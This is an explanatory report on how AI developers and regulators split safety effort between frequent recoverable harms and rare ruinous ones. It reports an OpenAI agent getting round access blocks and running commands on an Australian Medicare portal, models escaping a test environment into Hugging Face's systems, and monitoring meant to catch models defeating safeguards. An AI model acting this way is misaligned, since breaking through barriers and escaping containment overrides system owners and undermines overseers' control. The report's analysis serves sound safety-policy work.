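# Allocating safety effort between frequent minor AI harms and rare ruinous ones

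## What separates a recoverable AI harm from a ruinous one?

People who try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have limited time and money. A developer may be able to fund one more safety team, or a regulator another million dollars of work. Either could address failures that happen every day and that society can repair, such as wrong answers from chatbots, leaks of personal data, and unfair loan decisions. Or they could try to prevent disasters that have never happened, and may never happen, but that nobody could repair, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Some work may help against both, though how much is disputed. Any other work on one kind of harm takes time that could have gone to the other.

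In this report, "safety effort" means the staff, computing power, money, management time and regulatory attention that go into preventing or limiting harm. It includes computing power because testing a model takes the same chips as training one.

A harm is recoverable if the affected society can repair the damage, learn from it and carry on, even if individual victims cannot. A ruinous harm, or ruin, is a loss from which the affected system cannot recover, so no later gain can make up for it.

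*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI harms into three levels of severity, based on whether humanity can recover as well as on how many people are harmed. Individual and local harms include car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of private data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, documents more than 1,000 cases in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. Catastrophic harms affect about a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible. Existential harms end humanity or permanently prevent it from reaching its potential. The Black Death killed a third of Europe but counts as catastrophic rather than existential because Europe recovered. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as existential even if it killed few people.

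Grey and Segerie count even an event that would kill hundreds of millions of people as recoverable for humanity as a whole. They reason that people can learn from a catastrophe and build better safeguards, whereas protection against an existential disaster has to be in place beforehand. Laws and company policies set much lower thresholds for "catastrophic" risk. Applying Grey and Segerie's definition to a society that survives requires a value judgement, because whether it has lost its potential for good depends partly on what one thinks it could have become.

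A small example shows why recovery needs separate attention. A country with $100 billion of wealth faces two risks in the coming year. One is a repairable accident, with a one-in-ten chance of happening and a cost of $1 billion. The other is a total loss, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, which would destroy everything the country has. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms:

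- repairable accident: 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million
- total loss: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

Cutting either probability by a tenth would lower the expected loss by $10 million, so a regulator who looked only at that figure would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But the repairable accident leaves the country with $99 billion, people who know what went wrong, and time to change the rules, while the total loss leaves it no future in which to rebuild or change anything.

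Economists might answer that the sum is incomplete, because the $100 billion counts what the country owns but not what its people would have gone on to produce. Including that lost production makes total loss by far the larger risk in expectation. Others would say that ruin needs a separate rule whatever its dollar value, partly because a yearly chance of total loss accumulates over time. The choice affects the budget, since enough everyday harm can outweigh ruin if ruin has a dollar value, but may not under a separate rule.

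Losses have a heavy tail when a few extreme events account for much or most of the total. Influenza deaths follow this pattern. The 1918 pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, many times the toll of an ordinary flu season, and an estimate of the danger based on a few quiet decades would have been far too low. But a heavy tail describes how the sizes of losses are distributed and does not by itself imply ruin, as the world's recovery from the 1918 pandemic shows.

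### Frequent or rare, recoverable or not

An AI harm can be common or rare, and either kind can be repairable or irreversible, which gives four combinations. Discussions of AI risk often overlook two of them by treating rare harms and irreversible harms as the same category.

| | Society can recover | Society cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | A wrong answer, a biased hiring decision, a data leak | Common harms that slowly build up until people can no longer reverse them |
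| **Rare** | An AI failure that cuts off a region's electricity | Loss of control over AI systems; an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation |

When an AI system gives a wrong answer, someone notices and corrects it, and the developer can use any complaint to improve the next version. A regional blackout is far rarer and may cost lives, but engineers restore the power and study the failure. Grey and Segerie count even a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system among the harms that allow eventual recovery.

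People most easily overlook harms that are minor individually but become ruinous as they slowly build up. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay loses a little practice and can get it back next week. If most people handed over most of their thinking for several generations, there might be nobody left with the skill to notice an error or to manage without the machines. Grey and Segerie call this enfeeblement, and group it with the concentration of power and with the erosion of shared knowledge as generated text and images make truth harder to tell from fiction. All three can happen without any AI system malfunctioning. "Frequent" here describes the contributing events, since a society can suffer ruin only once. Nobody has established how far such a decline would have to go before people could no longer reverse it, or whether it would ever reach that point.

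Deciding which harms are both rare and final also takes care. Loss of control qualifies only if it is permanent, so an agent that engineers shut down after an hour does not count. An engineered pandemic might or might not be final. Grey and Segerie list engineered pandemics among the catastrophes from which humanity could recover, and they cite earlier work estimating an extremely low probability of collapse without any recovery. A pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would be one of the worst events in history, but it would still be recoverable in the strict sense. The case for treating pandemics as a risk of ruin depends on the chance of an even worse one, or of damage to institutions that outlasts the disease.

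Sorting harms by frequency alone would group the gradual loss of human skill with everyday complaints, where each case looks too small to matter. It would also group a blackout with loss of control over AI because both are rare, although only the blackout allows a second attempt.

Writers on AI safety also often divide problems into near-term and long-term. This division fits the table badly, since a present-day system might contribute to ruin and a future one might merely give wrong answers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found that it fits the research badly too. The review covered 383 papers, screened from a search of two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work and from citations followed from 11 influential papers. Some topics appeared on both sides of the divide, including adversarial robustness (a system's ability to work properly when given inputs designed to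 make it fail) and corrigibility (the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off). The search ended in November 2023 and left out most unreviewed papers, where AI companies publish much of their safety research, so the finding describes the academic literature better than the field today.

### Whose ruin?

The same AI harm can be ruinous for some people and recoverable for others. Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged the idea. The death is final for the teenager, and the family will never get back what it had, but the rest of society can investigate, change the product, compensate the parents and carry on.

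The philosopher Nick Bostrom rates a harm's scope and severity separately, in a scheme that Grey and Segerie reproduce. Scope runs from a single person, through a region, to all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable, through endurable, to crushing, which covers death and any permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. The teenager's death is personal in scope and crushing in severity. A brief worldwide chatbot outage is global in scope but barely noticeable to most of the people it affects.

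A lawsuit over the death could bankrupt the company that made the chatbot, ruining its owners, while its customers moved to another supplier. Managers therefore have reason to work hard to prevent harms that threaten the firm, whether or not those harms threaten anyone else's survival. But the owners of a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion through it, whether it does $20 billion of damage or destroys a country, so their financial interest gives them no extra reason to guard against the larger disaster.

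From here on, unless a sentence names another victim, "recoverable" and "ruinous" describe a harm's effect on a society, meaning a country or, if the harm crosses borders, humanity as a whole. A harm is "minor" if the loss is small relative to the society's ability to repair it, however much individual victims suffer.

Some scholars object to ranking harms this way. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation plainly meets that test. Yet they argue that people in the field often speak as though AI safety meant catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat other topics as marginal. Such boundaries influence which research gets priority and whom politicians regard as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce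 harm on its merits, and they want researchers on social harms to have a voice in political debates about safety.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also worry that if the public comes to equate AI safety with preventing human extinction, people who doubt the predictions of extinction may resist safety measures of every kind. Their survey of papers shows how much safety research is unrelated to extinction, but it does not measure whether the framing provokes that resistance.

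Neither objection makes all harms equal. Irreversibility is itself a reason to prevent a harm, and some researchers cite it to justify ranking improbable disasters high alongside present damage. A planner could accept everything Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose and still spend most of the budget on preventing ruinous harms, or most of it on everyday failures, depending on the probabilities and on what the money could achieve. But their argument does rule out dropping a harm from the comparison because of its label, before anyone has asked how many people it hurts, how badly, and whether it keeps falling on the same people.

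### A borderline case: the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one, broke into an Australian government website. The event is hard to place in the table because the damage was small but the behaviour was alarming.

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to study public spending on medicine, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The website repeatedly blocked the model's requests, and the model found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built from documents tabled in parliament, describes the steps. The model, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It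 then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found that it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

The damage from OpenAI's Medicare breach was recoverable. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or set up lasting access. McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that the information the agent took has since become public. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the incident "minor in terms of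 direct implications". He also called it completely unacceptable and warned that the implications could be more serious in other areas.

Albanese's two judgements are compatible because one concerns the damage and the other concerns the behaviour that caused it. An agent doing an ordinary research task met a barrier and broke through it. The harm here involved health statistics, but the same behaviour could also occur in a payment system or a power company's network, where it could do far more damage. Someone who classifies incidents by damage would put this one near the wrong answers, while someone who classifies them by behaviour would see it as one of many possible outcomes, most of them mild and a few perhaps very bad.

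There are reasons to be cautious about the more alarming reading. The agent failed against the Institute of Health and Welfare and succeeded against a portal with a serious flaw. Operators usually protect critical systems better than a statistics page. Compromising one server is also very far from causing a loss that a country could not survive, and there is no evidence in the record that the agent moved toward one.

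The slow discovery is harder to dismiss, because people can repair only the damage they know about. Information Age dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. If the agent had left itself a way back in, it could have used it for twelve weeks before the Australian government received any warning.

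OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the breach and the company's response, and described the event as a new kind of cyber incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, treats the gaps the breach exposed as more important than its immediate effects. The government had tested its procedures against malicious attackers, and they did not suit an incident in which nobody had intended an attack. According to McGuirk, the government's planned AI standards would require companies to report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Officials could then learn of an incident because of what the system did, even if the damage was slight.

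## How do developers and regulators split their effort now?

No leading AI developer publishes a budget that divides its safety effort between recoverable and ruinous harms. Outsiders have counted safety staff and research papers instead, and one company, Anthropic, has released some figures on how it uses its computing power. Most of these figures combine all kinds of safety work, so readers cannot tell from them how much goes to each kind of harm.

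More is public about regulators than about developers, because anyone can read the laws regulators enforce. Those laws specify which harms officials may act on, but readers can't tell from them how many people officials assign to each.

### Staff, papers and computing power

Roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked on AI safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Parmy Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

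The estimate has no fixed definition of safety work, so an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. A planner would also need separate figures for people who study whether models deceive their overseers and people who protect teenagers from harmful conversations, but the estimate combines them in a single total.

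Published research is easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog analysis, covered 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model classified each by its title as safety, capabilities (making models able to do more) or something else. Safety's share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at Google DeepMind.

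These trends are weak evidence about effort. The count appears to have missed many posts on Anthropic's separate site for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend). Companies also keep secret most of the research that makes their best models more capable, so counting publications can overstate the share of their effort that goes to safety.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, which by its figures is about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the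 universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented answers, some of which have already led to lawsuits.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of papers on harms in everyday use partly to commercial incentives, since research on a product's harms can hurt its sales or invite regulation. Outside researchers lack the records of how people use the models. Companies may also fix everyday failures without writing papers about them. The shortage does not mean that the remaining papers are about catastrophe, because research before release includes alignment work to make chatbots accurate and polite.

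*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used categories closer to this report's distinction between frequent minor harms and rare ruinous ones. Silva used a language model to give one main label to each of 69,290 papers, based on their titles and abstracts. Ten leading conferences had accepted the papers between 2020 and 2025. "AI ethics" meant research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. "AI safety" meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

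Part of that contrast follows from the definitions, because a paper on racial discrimination would normally be labelled ethics. Many safety papers also study a technical property of models without mentioning a victim in their abstracts, though their results may still protect people. The definitions are less likely to explain the growth, since they were the same every year. The growth shows academic attention moving towards severe harms, but not whether ethics research would otherwise have grown faster.

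Computing power may be a better guide to what companies do, because they have to divert it from other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures. The snapshot improves on counting papers, but it leaves out staff and money.

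In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that every developer log its computing jobs, sort them into categories and publish the totals after an independent audit. Their sample disclosure, for a hypothetical company, gives 64% of computing power to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to programs that check for misuse. The categories separate work that makes models more capable from work that does not, so a developer could follow the proposal exactly without revealing how much of its other research concerned ruin and how much concerned wrong answers.

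### Grades for present and existential harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies separately on the harms their products cause now and on their preparation for existential harms. Seven experts in AI and AI governance assessed nine companies using evidence from before 4 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
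|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grade for current harms draws on nine indicators, including scores on standard safety tests, user privacy, response to serious incidents, and military use of the company's models. The grade for existential safety draws on four: the company's strategy for existential safety, its internal monitoring and control, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Seven of the nine companies scored higher on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both.

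The grades in the table don't prove that companies neglect ruinous harm, because they don't measure spending. The reviewers marked against absolute standards, so a company could spend heavily on a problem that nobody knows how to solve and still get a D. For example, they questioned methods of reading a model's internal workings and its written reasoning, on the ground that "detection is not prevention". A company that spent more on those methods would not necessarily have earned a better grade.

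The institute also campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In another area, one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Outside experts gave the grades, but the institute chose what they graded. The low marks for existential safety are good evidence that these reviewers find the companies' preparations inadequate, but we can infer little from them about how much the companies spend on those preparations.

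### OpenAI's rule for sorting harms

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out a general principle of addressing each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". Under this principle, a small harm that the company could easily prevent might take priority over a large one that it could do little about.

For the gravest risks the company has a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria, and the company "tracks" an AI capability only if the resulting risk meets all of them:

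- plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI has, or could build, tests of the capability that closely follow the danger
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage
- net new: nobody could have done the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in 2021
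- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right

Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). In each area OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could open up a new route, and needs safeguards during development. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but, unlike the rules in some older industries, sets no maximum probability of disaster.

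A wrong answer or a biased hiring decision fails the rule's severity requirement, so OpenAI does not weigh it against a cyberattack. The company says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The gradual loss of human skill described earlier might be severe and irreversible, but it would probably fail because nobody has a test for how far it has gone.

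The last criterion nearly separates ruinous harm from recoverable harm, but the word "or" makes it much broader. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would qualify because its effects were immediate, even if the country had repaired all the damage a year later. Thousands of deaths is also far below Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, which is about a tenth of humanity. The framework therefore covers both very large recoverable harms and possible routes to ruin. Self-improvement is the clearest of those routes, since OpenAI says it is concerned that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to keep control of the system.

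Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, because OpenAI cannot enforce a threshold it cannot test for. But the requirement also gives poorly understood dangers a lower status, as "research categories" for which OpenAI develops tests and explanations of how the harm might happen. These include a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly in tests, and undermining the safeguards around it. Several conceivable routes to a permanent loss of control are therefore outside the tracked categories. The framework still addresses them to some extent, since a model that reaches a threshold in a tracked area also requires a report on safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour.

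The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework downgraded some key risk areas and excluded others, one of which was persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles persuasion through written rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence campaigns. Moving persuasion to other staff did not necessarily reduce the effort spent on it, but it is no longer one of the risks that can hold up a release under the framework.

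Silva writes that most other companies' frameworks similarly set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. The exceptions are the frameworks of the chip designer Nvidia, which covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the developer Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

### Work outside the framework

Other teams at OpenAI can still put a lot of work into a harm that does not meet the company's five criteria. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how more than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve the chatbot's replies to people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, talked of suicide, or had become emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI estimated that the changes cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, depending on the kind of conversation.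 The company wrote those standards and assessed itself against them, and the figures do not measure how many people came to less harm.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It is unclear whether deaths spread across many separate conversations could ever add up to "severe harm" under the framework. OpenAI did say it would add emotional dependence and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. Such tests can make work on everyday harm a routine part of a release, so that no one has to argue for it each time.

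OpenAI's announcements show both kinds of work continuing. Its *Safety* page for autumn 2026 lists new protections for teenagers and an update on preventing violence, alongside a system for tracking and stopping AI computing jobs. The list does not show how much OpenAI spends on each, and companies have reason to publicise the work that customers and legislators ask about.

In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson denied a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

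In both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a team still oversees them all. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change seems to have been in how the work is organised, not in the amount of effort. Organisation could still matter, because a danger that combines several subjects, such as a model using its hacking ability to escape oversight, needs someone responsible for all of it.

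### What pauses and monitoring cost

Companies also divide their safety effort by putting some work off. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

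A second alarm came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI took these steps while the evidence was still preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

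OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for desired results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. Some work on Astra continued under the new security rules, while many other computing jobs waited for engineers to move them to safer systems. The company moved safety and alignment jobs first, so that research had priority, at least during the slowdown.

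The same document gives one of the few estimates any developer has made of the resources a safeguard uses. Programs now inspect a model's internal activity for each small piece of text it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

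The 20% is measured against the computing power used by the jobs OpenAI monitors, not against the company's total. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored jobs used a tenth of all its computing power, for example, the monitoring would add about 2% to the total. Nor can all of the monitoring be counted as effort to prevent ruinous harm, because the system looks for agents that go where they should not, whether the likely damage is small or ruinous.

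OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

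Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down. By the end of November, it had decided to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

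The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's decision to delay one training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because smaller-scale research and competitors' work would continue in the meantime. Larsen and Dean, who publish with the same group, estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. Both estimates come from models of a process that nobody has yet observed, so the large difference between them is more informative than either number.

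A pause can do more than postpone danger. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that slowing down should mean giving a developer enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. By her test, six weeks in which a developer fixed a serious security flaw would be worth more than a year in which its safety staff learned nothing. The drawbacks of a pause are easier to see than its benefits, since computing jobs sit idle and products arrive late.

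Developers also seem less willing to commit in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for competitors.

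### California's two laws

California passed laws on both kinds of harm within a few weeks in 2025. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with catastrophic risk. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

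Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A catastrophe under the act can therefore be fully recoverable, like the $1 billion accident in the earlier example. The act's financial threshold is also hundreds of times lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

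The act does not tell developers how to split their effort. It requires the largest ones to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose. A developer therefore writes most of its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

The first allegation of a breach came within weeks, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The programming model was the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to face the heaviest duties, so the act may depend more on publicity than on fines.

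California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on the same day and addresses harm to individual users. Operators of chatbots that offer human-like company must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

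The two laws differ in who bears the cost of enforcement. SB 243 lets an injured user or a bereaved family sue without waiting for an official to act, while SB 53 requires the attorney general to decide that a case is worth the state's time. Lawsuits over everyday harm could therefore grow with the number of victims, but enforcement against catastrophic risk depends on an office with many other duties. Neither law created a specialist regulator whose budget would show how much the state spends on each problem.

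More legislation on both kinds of harm may follow. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it supported four California bills. One of them, SB 1119, would protect young people who use AI, and another, AB 1864, is meant to make it harder to use AI to create biological threats. The other two would set up arrangements for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which could help address either kind of harm.

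### Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union covers both kinds of harm in a single law, the AI Act of 2024. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure. A company that builds a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and let people oversee it. These duties depend on how the system is used, so they apply even if it is small and simple.

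The act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, based on what a model could do in any setting. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI lists four categories of systemic risk in its account of how it meets these duties and California's: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

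Harmful manipulation overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from its own framework in 2025. The company now has to address those risks to comply with European law, though it describes its approach as exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, because an influence campaign consists of many messages that may each look harmless. In this case, the law has expanded a company's list of severe risks to include one that builds up slowly.

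The EU AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, both for breaking most of its rules on high-risk systems and for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, but that includes people who promote AI in industry and research. The work on high-risk systems is spread over 27 countries, so adding up the effort on each side would take 28 sets of accounts, few of which separate AI from other products.

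Timing may affect the balance more than the fines do. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for uses such as recruitment and credit. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. On that timetable, officials would police systemic risk for more than a year before they could enforce the main protections against a biased hiring system, though existing laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply.

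In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and changed its remit. The new remit covers the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The new remit does not separate everyday harms from extreme ones, although some people saw it as a move from one to the other. It still covers fraud, which is frequent and which society recovers from. Bias is no longer covered because of its subject, and existing bodies such as the data protection and equality regulators remain responsible for it. The institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, which pays for research on both weapons and ordinary crime. It has no legal power to stop a release, so its influence depends on developers giving it access to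 their models and acting on what it finds.

The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute reports that a year later the department used export-control rules to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of the model's release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The order shows that a government can stop a leading model quickly when it fears a severe harm, even without a safety law written for the purpose.

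## Why does repeated exposure to a small chance of ruin matter so much?

A society that faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin this year will very probably survive, but it may face the same chance again next year. The hazard rate is the probability of ruin in a given period if ruin has not already happened. If the hazard rate is p every year, the society's chance of surviving one year is 1 − p, its chance of surviving two years is (1 − p)², and its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

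| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Recoverable harms add up more gently. A country that has a $1 billion accident every ten years loses $10 billion in a century, but it can pay for each accident out of what it earns before the next.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) warns against judging each exposure as a one-off. If a tiny risk of ruin seems reasonable once, it will seem reasonable again, and people who keep accepting it will eventually be ruined. The paper bases a strict policy rule on this arithmetic.

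Suppose nine AI developers each release four models a year, and each release carries a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin. A manager deciding on one release would see a 99.99% chance of avoiding ruin. But over a century, the companies would make 3,600 releases, with about a 30% chance of ruin overall. The numbers are invented, but they show how the total risk can grow large even if no single company takes a large risk.

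The formula assumes a known annual risk, but nobody knows the risk for AI. Suppose experts think it equally likely that AI poses no risk of ruin and that it poses a risk of 0.2% a year. Their average estimate is 0.1%, which in the table gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. The correct figure is 57%, the average of a 100% chance of survival if there is no risk and a 14% chance if the risk is 0.2%. Each year without ruin also makes the no-risk case slightly more likely. Using the experts' average estimate in the formula therefore exaggerates the long-run danger, and the error grows with their disagreement.

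### Why an average over many worlds misleads

Suppose 1,000 copies of a country each face a 1% chance of ruin every year, and each copy that survives the year grows 3% richer. The average wealth of all the copies, counting the ruined ones as zero, grows by about 2% a year, since 0.99 × 1.03 = 1.0197. After 500 years, the average is about 17,000 times its starting level. But half of the copies have probably been ruined by year 69, and only six or seven are likely to remain after 500 years.

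The average is correct, but it describes almost none of the copies. People live in one country, one year after another, and growth in a copy that survives does not help the people in a copy that doesn't. Gamblers face the same problem when deciding how much to stake, and the Kelly betting rule is one answer to it.

An average over many cases is usually a good guide to everyday harms. If a hospital group uses an AI tool on a million scans a year, and each scan has an independent 0.1% chance of an error, the group will see close to 1,000 errors every year. The group can budget for them and check whether a new version of the tool makes fewer.

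Some economists would still choose the policy with the highest average, arguing that a few immensely rich survivors could outweigh all the ruined copies. That is a value judgement and can't be settled by arithmetic, but a planner who makes it would be accepting near-certain ruin in exchange for a very small chance of enormous wealth.

### Hazards that fall over time

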